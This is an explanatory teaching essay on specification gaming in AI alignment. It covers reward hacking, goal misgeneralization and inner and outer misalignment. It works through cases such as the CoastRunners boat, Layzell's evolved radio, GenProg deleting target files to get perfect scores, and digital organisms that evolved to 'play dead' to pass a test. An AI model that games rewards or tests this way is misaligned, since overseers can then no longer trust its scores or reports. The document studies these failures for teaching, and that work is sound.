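# Specification gaming case studies used in teaching AI alignment

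## Terms needed to read the cases

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of a task without achieving the outcome its designer intended. AI alignment is the field that works on making AI systems do what people intend, and courses on it teach specification gaming through a small set of published cases, mostly from video games, simulated robots and evolutionary computing. A common first example is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. The agent ended up circling in a lagoon and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

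Teachers like to begin with the boat example because it really happened and nobody needs mathematics to see that circling is not racing. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) puts it first among its examples for policymakers, and Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses it to ask students what the lesson might be for autonomous vehicles or robotics. OpenAI drew the general lesson that designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easy to measure that usually goes along with it. Because the story is so short, students can easily confuse what the designers wanted, what they rewarded and what the agent learned to do. Distinguishing them takes some knowledge of how training works.

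### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, for what happens. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In most of the modern cases, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At first, these produce more or less random actions. The agent then plays an episode, such as one boat race. At each step, the policy selects an action based on the current screen, and the environment returns a new screen and a reward. The learning algorithm uses the rewards to change the parameters slightly, so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely in similar situations and the others become less likely. The cycle repeats with the updated policy, often for millions of steps.

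In symbols, the algorithm searches for parameters $\theta$ that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in state $s_{t+1}$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's intent influences the policy only through the choice of $R$ and the training environment, because the formula has no term for it.

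Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates. Each candidate describes a possible solution, such as a circuit, described by a string of bits that sets its connections, or a robot's controller, described by its numbers. A program builds or simulates every candidate, scores it with a fitness function and discards the low scorers. It copies the rest with random changes, often mixing parts of two parents, and scores the new generation the same way. A candidate normally gets one score for its whole performance, and nothing indicates in advance which change would improve it.

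*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "base optimizer" for both procedures. A base optimizer searches through possible algorithms for one that scores well, whether the score is a reward or a fitness value. It keeps whatever raised the score and does not separately check how the score came about.

### Two gaps between three goals

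The intended goal is what the designer wants the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. In CoastRunners, it was to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The proxy reward is the measurable quantity that training rewards in place of the intended goal, such as the game's score in CoastRunners. In evolutionary search, the fitness function serves as the proxy reward. The third term is the goal that the trained policy pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. This definition does not require the system to have desires or an internal representation of the goal.

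Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the intended goal and the proxy reward. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the goal that the trained system pursues. The boat is a case of outer misalignment because the agent was very good at collecting points, but the points measured the wrong thing.

Outer misalignment can arise when a reward function mixes what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often do this. Outer misalignment can also arise when a proxy is accurate only until something optimizes it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success is proportional to the bleach it uses, and so rewards bleach consumption. The robot may then pour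 bleach down the drain.

Inner misalignment puzzles students more, because they don't see how training that pushes a policy towards reward could produce a policy that pursues something else. Reward changes the policy's parameters during training. Once training is over, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the agent's actions no longer depend on the objective that shaped it. With an ordinary policy network, an engineer could delete the reward function and the agent would go on choosing the same actions. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the same point with a robot that picks up trash. Rewarding the robot for picking up trash strengthens the routines that recognise trash and put it away, and the finished agent runs on those routines.

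Shah and colleagues report an experiment that shows this. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. After training, the researchers swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed it while its penalties mounted. The policy received the agent's past reward as an input but had not learned to change course in response.

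A policy can act without using the reward. Reward still matters in some running systems, because some agents plan with a learned model of it and others keep learning after deployment.

### A cleaning robot that can fail either way

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates most of its points with a fictional office-cleaning robot. One of its examples of an easily checked training signal is whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A variant of this robot can show both kinds of misalignment. Suppose the designers want a clean office and give the robot one point for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt.

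The robot might learn to sweep the dirt under a rug or to face the wall, and so earn full reward while the office is still dirty. This is outer misalignment, because the reward was based on the camera's view and the designers wanted a clean floor.

Suppose instead that every training office had a pale floor and only dark dirt, such as soil and coffee grounds. A policy of removing dark patches earns as much there as a policy of removing dirt, and training may produce either. The designers then move the robot to an office with a black-patterned carpet, where someone has spilled flour. If it has learned to remove dark patches, the robot scrubs the pattern and leaves the flour in full view of its camera, so it earns almost nothing. This is inner misalignment. A perfect sensor for cleanliness would not have prevented it, since both policies would still have earned the same reward in the training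 offices.

One cannot always tell a faulty reward from a wrongly learned goal by watching the system. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that makes new messes because it earns reward for cleaning them up. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that scatters the dust it has just swept so that it can sweep again. It learned to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which had gone along with a clean floor during training. The two robots would look much the same to an observer, but their reward functions differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a quick test: the unwanted behaviour scores high on the reward if the reward is at fault, and low if the system has learned the wrong goal. The test works only if one knows the reward and can compute it for the behaviour in question, so it makes sense to look for the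 exact reward in each published case before classifying it.

### Names for the failures

The definition of specification gaming at the start of this section follows Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*. Their everyday example is a student who copies another's homework and gets the right answers without learning anything. They blame the specification, not the learning algorithm; a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. Sometimes the loophole is an environment flaw, meaning a bug or missing constraint in the simulator or test setting that lets a system succeed by unintended means.

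Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system that is trained or scored with a reward signal. Amodei and colleagues say it occurs when the objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The robot that faces the wall and the boat are both reward hackers in this sense.

Most of the well-known examples are case reports, which describe a single observed behaviour without a control condition or a count of how often it occurs. OpenAI's post on the boat gives an average score, but not how many agents the company trained or how many ended up in the lagoon. A case report can establish that a behaviour is possible, which is often all a teacher needs.

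Goal misgeneralization takes more evidence to establish because the claim covers behavior in both training and a new situation. It means that in the new situation, the system competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training. Shah and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, in which two sets of parameter values can do equally well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. In capability misgeneralization, the system stops acting competently towards any goal. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

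Langosco and colleagues formally defined the difference between these failures. They compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent follows in the new environment. The path has probability $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ if it comes from a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the agent's paths, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In most published cases, therefore, people judge whether a system is acting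 "competently" by watching it.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Without this condition, one could mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

The distinction matters in practice. In the sphere experiment, a broken agent would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas the agent that competently followed the wrong bot scored well below zero. Fixing one failure can also make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased model of reward. Improving the model of the environment would make the agent less clumsy, but also more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

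A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on an objective of its own. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the model is one level below the process that trained it.) Hubinger and colleagues stress that the term describes a model's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, good performance alone does not show that a network is a mesa-optimizer, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate one. The dark-patch robot would misgeneralize whether it ran a planner that ranks routes by the dark patches they remove or relied on a set of simple reflexes.

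### Where the words come from

Amodei and colleagues introduced "reward hacking" to this literature in 2016 as one of five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimization" in 2019, partly to replace "optimization daemons", which they found too anthropomorphic. They also distinguished inner from outer alignment. Krakovna and colleagues published their definition of specification gaming in 2020 with a collection of about 60 examples. "Goal misgeneralization" is the newest of these terms. Langosco and colleagues first used "objective robustness failure", then adopted the new name from Shah and colleagues.

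Authors do not use these words consistently. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) cites the boat under "reward gaming", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the same term for the 2016 cleaning robot, although the original paper used "reward hacking". Authors also disagree about what inner alignment covers. Hubinger and colleagues confined the term to mesa-optimizers, while Shah and colleagues apply inner misalignment to goal misgeneralization in general, with or without internal search. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so on their usage one could call the pale-floored offices a specification error too.

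The sections below use "specification gaming" as the general term, for evolved systems as well as trained ones, and "reward hacking" only where a source uses it. They use "inner misalignment" in the wider sense, which includes any wrongly learned goal, whether or not the system is a mesa-optimizer.

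## The evolved radio and other case reports from evolutionary search

The oldest cases used in AI alignment courses come from evolutionary search, where a fitness function takes the place of a reward. In the best known, Paul Layzell, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories in Bristol, tried to evolve circuits that would generate a steady electrical signal, but some of them amplified signals from nearby computers instead. He and Jon Bird, of the University of Sussex, give the original account in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002).

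### The oscillator experiment

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a regular rate. Engineers usually set that rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how quickly the charge drains away. Slow oscillators need large capacitors, which are hard to build into a chip and expensive to add outside it. Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at 25 kHz (25,000 cycles per second) without any capacitors.

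He had built a testbed called the evolvable motherboard, a triangular grid of electronic switches with sockets for components. A computer can open and close the switches to connect the components in any combination. Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, put the number of switches at about 1,500. In this experiment the components were ten bipolar transistors, which can amplify a signal. Each candidate was a list of switch settings. The computer applied the settings, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle and scored the output of the real circuit. Anything in the laboratory that affected a circuit could therefore affect its score.

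Ten transistors wired at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary experiments Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and evolution did not get started, because when no candidate oscillates, they all score the same and selection cannot favor any of them. He therefore rewarded the amplitude of the output even when the output was only noise. Amplification is a reasonable intermediate step, because an oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds part of its output back into its input. But this reward also let a circuit score points by amplifying a signal it had not generated.

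### The fitness function, with numbers

With the absolute-value bars that a target frequency requires, the fitness function is

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz} \\[6pt] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the amplitude of the output and $f$ its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The measurement lasts 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so their ratio is 1 for a constant frequency and falls towards 0 as the frequency varies more. The bracket is largest when $f$ equals the target of 25 kHz. Copying the formula as plain text can lose the bars, which reduces the bracket to $-f$ and would give frequencies below the target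 a higher score than the target itself.

The constant $k$ comes from the measuring equipment. A converter turned frequency into voltage, with 25 kHz giving 3 volts, so the frequency part of the score could reach at most 3. The 60 Hz limit kept the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply from counting as oscillation.

The converter also prevented aliasing, in which a device samples a fast signal too infrequently and records it as a slower one, as can happen when a spinning wheel is filmed. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes evolved circuits that met their fitness goal by aliasing a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the target frequency. Layzell's equipment ruled out that exploit, but it still had a different loophole.

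A few invented numbers show how the scoring works. They assume that the amplitude, like the frequency term, is in volts.

| Circuit | Amplitude | Range of frequencies | Average frequency | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady oscillator | 0.10 V | 24.9–25.1 kHz | 25 kHz | 0.10 + 0.992 × 3.00 = 3.08 |
| Amplified radio signal | 0.03 V | 20–24 kHz | 22 kHz | 0.03 + 0.833 × 2.64 = 2.23 |
| Amplified noise | 0.03 V | 5–45 kHz | 25 kHz | 0.03 + 0.111 × 3.00 = 0.36 |
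| Silent circuit | 0 V | none | none | 0 |

The radio scores lower than a true oscillator but much higher than everything else. Layzell's algorithm selected candidates by rank and copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. In a population with no oscillator, a circuit like the radio would therefore survive and leave the most offspring, however far it was from the intended goal. An oscillator could still displace it if the search later produced one.

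Bird and Layzell attribute the radio to the reward for amplifying noise. In the example, though, amplitude contributes only 0.03 of the radio's 2.23 points. The amplitude term would have mattered mostly at the start, when it gave amplifiers an advantage over silent circuits. Once an amplifier had picked up a fairly regular signal, nearly all its points would have come from the frequency term, which a signal could satisfy by staying steady for 2 milliseconds.

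### Oscillators, radios and a soldering iron

Ten of the 20 runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1 percent of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators to reach their target frequency after evolving entirely in hardware.

Some other circuits had high fitness but looked wrong on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time. Their signals measured only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The weakest were barely strong enough for the converter, which needed more than 10 millivolts to respond. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, and that these signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to score well.

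A radio receiver needs an aerial and, in this case, an extremely high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the faint signal. The copper tracks of the motherboard's printed circuit board served as the aerial and were connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 megohms. A simple test confirmed the high impedance. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched earth. The paper does not report switching off the PCs to see whether the signal disappeared, which would have tested its source more directly.

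Other circuits depended on the laboratory in less obvious ways. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because they had been using it as a path to 0 volts. He confirmed this in simulation, where the circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They did not need the iron to oscillate. Once reloaded, the same circuit worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit relied on an initial condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only when the switches closed in one particular sequence. A tiny disturbance in the power supply was apparently enough to upset this condition.

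Even the successful oscillators were hard to explain. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. A simulated circuit failed to oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance the authors expected. The fitness function had rewarded circuits for oscillating at 25 kHz with these particular components in this particular room.

### A success in sensor research

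Bird and Layzell were interested in how new sense organs evolve, and they presented the radio as a rare example of this happening in a machine, not as a warning. Researchers who evolve sensors usually work in simulation, where they have to specify in advance which signals exist and how a sensor can respond to them. A simulated robot can improve its sensors but cannot start to detect something its designers left out. Layzell's circuits, by contrast, came to receive radio waves although nobody had planned for them to.

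Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor, an electrochemical "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed a limited current through electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, and threads of iron grew between them. When the device behaved as he wanted, he allowed it more current so the threads could grow further. After about half a day, it could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell argue that a device that builds its own sensor has to exist in the physical world, and that its parts must have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of stimulus. The 2003 article in *Leonardo* by Bird and colleagues, whose authors include an artist, recommends the same approach for interactive artworks.

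Bird and Layzell accepted that circuits of this kind often fail when conditions change. They thought constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would also rule out discoveries like the radio.

Whether the radio was a failure therefore depends on the intended goal. Layzell wrote the fitness function to obtain an oscillator, and by that standard the radio is a clear case of specification gaming. Whether it is also a case of outer misalignment is debatable, because the result can be attributed to the laboratory environment as well as to the fitness function.

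### How the story changes in retelling

Early press coverage was quite careful. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quoted Bird and Layzell on how hard it was to work out what the successful oscillators were doing. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credited the experiment to "a team from Duke University", although neither Bird nor Layzell worked there. A Duke web page hosts a copy of the paper, which may explain the mistake.

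*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, departs from the original account in ways that matter more for teaching. It describes a single circuit that earned a "near-perfect fitness score", whereas Bird and Layzell write of "some circuits" with high fitness and give no score for any of them. It also leaves out the ten successful runs, so a reader could easily think that the search produced a radio instead of an oscillator, when it produced both. It says that capacitors were excluded to force the algorithm towards a non-obvious solution, but the reason given in the original was their cost and size on chips.

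The ten successes are worth including in accounts of the experiment because they made the flaw in the fitness function harder to recognise than if every run had produced a radio. Layzell got what he wanted in half of his runs, and he found the radios only because he looked at the signals as well as the scores.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Layzell had reason to think he could do without capacitors, because an earlier experiment at Sussex had done something similar. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson evolved the configuration of a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can reconnect. The output was supposed to be steadily high for one tone and steadily low for the other. The circuit had no clock and no external components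 for timing the tones. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the signals it had to distinguish, and many people told Thompson that the task couldn't be done.

To score a candidate, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. The fitness was the size of the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. Under a first version of this formula, circuits that merely copied the input to the output scored slightly above zero because of small quirks in how the equipment summed the two waves, and the search got stuck on them. Before getting the famous result, Thompson adjusted the weights of the two sums until copying scored zero. He had also tried a cruder measure, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1,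 but that had failed too.

By about generation 4,100 the circuit made no visible errors. Thompson then looked for cells he could hold at a constant value without harming performance, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

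The circuit worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C temperature range it had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the windows on a cold evening, small errors appeared. He also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The previously best candidate lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but another came within 0.1 percent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

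Teachers sometimes put this circuit next to the radio. Both exploited physical properties that a human designer would have ignored, but the circuit did what Thompson wanted. It would have fallen short if he had wanted a design for mass production, because the fitness function didn't reward working on other chips. Thompson saw this and proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

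### Falling creatures, empty lists and a weightless landing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of this kind from the researchers who experienced them. It lists Thompson's circuit among the unexpected but valid solutions. Its statement that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature is a little stronger than Thompson's measurements support. Other stories involve a clear gap between the fitness function and the intended goal.

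In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and tried to get them to walk. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead of limbs, the creatures evolved tall rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to cover more ground. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

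Peter Krcah later evolved similar creatures to jump. He first defined fitness as the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that didn't move. If the small creature's centre of gravity is at mid-height, a 7 cm jump raises it to 14.5 cm. A uniform tower 30 cm tall scores higher without jumping because its centre of gravity is already at 15 cm.

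Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, so that a static tower would score nothing. Scores rose almost tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw that the best of them weren't jumping either. They had a heavy "head" on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air.

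GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolution, uses the number of tests a candidate program passes as its fitness function. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program with a bug and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and all its peers.

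The problem may also be in the simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Candidates scored well if they stopped the plane with little mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. Rewarding low stress was sensible, but the simulator calculated the force incorrectly. Feldt later drew on the episode in work on using evolution to find software bugs.

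### How far a case report can be trusted

A single well-described case can refute a general claim. The empty-list case, for example, refutes the claim that a program which passes its tests must work. The stories in the collection also come from the researchers themselves, which guards against the kind of drift found in retellings of the radio story.

Many of these reports also identify the cause. Sims let his creatures settle before measuring them, which removed the advantage of falling over, and they later evolved other ways to move. This is close to an experiment, since he changed the suspected flaw and observed a change in behaviour. The evidence for what caused the radio result is weaker. Bird and Layzell had a plausible mechanism and the test with the hand, but they describe no run in a shielded room or with the amplitude term removed once evolution was under way.

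None of the cases gives a usable estimate of how often specification gaming occurs. Bird and Layzell count the successful runs but not the radios. They do not explain what happened in the other ten runs, half the total, so these cannot be assumed to have produced radios. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose fitness functions had always worked would have had nothing to submit. But researchers also commonly fix an exploit and publish only the final run, so many cases never reach the literature. These two biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. Lehman and colleagues believe that misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in their field, but they leave a survey of practitioners to future work.

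Readers can also easily see too much purpose in these stories, most of all in one from Charles Ofria, who was studying small self-copying programs, or digital organisms. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. After he made the inputs random to match the normal environment, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

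Selection alone explains the behavior that Lehman and colleagues describe as "playing dead". The organisms didn't need to represent the test or want to pass it, though it is hard to describe what happened without making them sound cunning. Ofria's test deleted mutants that copied themselves quickly under all conditions. A mutant that happened to stop copying itself on the test inputs, but did so quickly elsewhere, survived and multiplied.

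The same is true of the radio. The search process compared scores, but the circuits it produced were ten transistors and some switches, and nothing in them represented 25 kHz or a high score. If Layzell had moved one to a room without computers, it would presumably have lost its signal and done nothing to find another.

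## Game and robot agents that scored well without doing the task

A reinforcement learning agent can build up a high total score by repeating something small and easy, whereas an evolved circuit receives a single score. The CoastRunners boat is the best known example of this repetition, and some of the other cases below are similar. The cases in this section date from 2016 to 2023, and in each one researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on a game or a simulated robot task.

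### The lagoon in CoastRunners

OpenAI ran CoastRunners in Universe, its software for training and measuring agents, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The company used the game's score as a proxy reward, assuming it would reflect the intended goal of finishing the race. Instead, the boat stayed in a lagoon and timed its circles to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It also caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

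According to OpenAI, circling earned more points than a boat can earn by completing the course in the normal way. OpenAI also reports a score 20 percent above that of human players, but does not say how many people played or whether they were trying to win the race or collect points. Anyone trying to win would have passed up some targets, so the 20 percent figure does not measure how far circling beats the best possible race.

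Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and list it among the games in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard research interface to Atari games. OpenAI's post does not support this, since it places the game in the Universe platform, shows a web game in its picture, and never mentions Atari.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers give along the way because the final goal is too rare or too distant to learn from. The points do work this way, but they came with the game and were not added by OpenAI, which mentions no separate reward for finishing.

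### When circling beats finishing

A small invented example shows why circling can be the better plan. Suppose that every target is worth 10 points and that the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 per second. One circle of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three targets, and the points arrive at the end of the circle. Over 10 seconds the discount is $x = 0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. A boat that circles forever earns

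$$V_{\text{circle}} = 30\,(x + x^2 + x^3 + \dots) = \frac{30x}{1-x} \approx 284$$

The race takes 100 seconds and passes two targets every 10 seconds. To give racing a better chance, the example adds a bonus of 100 points for crossing the line, after which the episode ends:

$$V_{\text{race}} = 20\,(x + x^2 + \dots + x^{10}) + 100\,x^{10} \approx 120 + 37 = 157$$

Circling easily beats racing, and with these numbers it does so for every value of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, because it earns more points per second from the start and never stops earning them. The bonus would have to exceed about 448 points, the value of almost 45 targets, for racing to be the better plan.

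The designer could also change the lagoon:

| Lagoon | Circling | Racing | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets, 10-second circle | 284 | 157 | Circle |
| Two targets, 10-second circle | 189 | 157 | Circle |
| Three targets moved apart, 20-second circle | 135 | 157 | Race |
| Three targets that never reappear | 27 | 157 | Race |

Removing one target is not enough. Moving the targets further apart works if a circle then takes more than about 17 seconds. Stopping the targets from reappearing also works, though not perfectly. The boat then finishes the race, but its best plan, worth 169 points, is to go round the lagoon once first and start 10 seconds late.

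There is a more general repair for shaping rewards. Krakovna and colleagues note that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". To build a reward of this kind, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for each step. Going forward then earns points and going back costs points. Over a whole path, nearly all the terms cancel:

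$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the boat circles forever, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. They add up to the same amount if it finishes, provided the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the race. These rewards can guide the boat while it learns, but they cannot make circling more attractive than racing. If they replaced the points for hitting targets, the two plans would differ only in the bonus for finishing.

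OpenAI suggested other remedies. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its episodes, and OpenAI thought very little feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, although OpenAI warned that this could carry over the wrong lesson, such as that driving off the road hardly matters. The post reports no test of any of these remedies on CoastRunners, and no run with the targets in other places. Dharna and colleagues think a different layout would probably have prevented the circling. The calculation makes that plausible, but it uses invented numbers.

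The same collection includes a case from the strategy game StarCraft II that closely resembles the lagoon example. Researchers wanted a team of agents to defeat an enemy army and rewarded them for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back. The agents learned to hold off from killing Protoss units, wait for their shields to recover and then shoot at them again. The researchers had to fix this before they could continue.

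### Q*bert: a baited enemy and a flood of points

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games to test whether a very simple evolution strategy, of a kind dating from the 1970s, could compete with a newer one from OpenAI. One of the games was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and has to change the colour of every cube while avoiding enemies.

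Their algorithm starts from one policy network with about 1.7 million parameters. It makes 798 copies, adds different random noise to each, lets every copy play one game and ranks the copies by score. It then moves the original parameters towards those of the best 50:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in the $i$-th best copy, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and the weights $w_i$ make better copies count for more. The only feedback was the final score of a whole game, so that score was the proxy reward. The intended goal, as a player would understand it, was to complete one level after another.

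One agent picked up some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy brought in enough points to win an extra life, so it could keep repeating this.

Baiting worked partly because Chrabaszcz and colleagues let an episode continue after the agent lost a life, so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. Many Atari experiments end the training episode when a life is lost. Under that rule, jumping off the edge would have cut off all further reward, so baiting would not have been worthwhile. But ending episodes this way also discourages sensible sacrifices.

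Chrabaszcz and colleagues also left the rewards at full size, whereas other researchers often limit each reward to between −1 and 1. They think this led agents to chase large rewards and sometimes neglect the main objective. In the game Alien, for example, their agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where new enemies appear to score points by eliminating them. It could not detect when the invincibility had run out.

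Another Q*bert agent found a bug. After completing the first level, it jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they do not know why. The flaw was in the environment, as with the simulator quirks that OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents later exploited. Nobody identified the Q*bert fault, so nobody could repair it directly, but a designer could still avoid the problem by rewarding completed levels instead of points.

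The bug was also unreliable. The same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how long the agent had to sit still at the start. The three training runs with the simple algorithm averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points, while the best run with OpenAI's algorithm averaged 12,775. The highest average and its spread of 433,050 are consistent with eight games of roughly 970,000 points and 22 games of a few thousand. This is therefore almost certainly the run with the bug, and its average is far from the score of any single game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which run produced the baiting agent.

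"Back to Basics: Benchmarking Canonical Evolution Strategies for Playing Atari" reported no fix for either Q*bert exploit and presented both as evidence of what evolution strategies can do. This was reasonable for its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to compare algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent solves the task through a loophole, and finding one may even be a good sign. Although the baiting agent failed at Q*bert as people play it, it did well at the task its designers had set for their algorithm, which was to get a high score.

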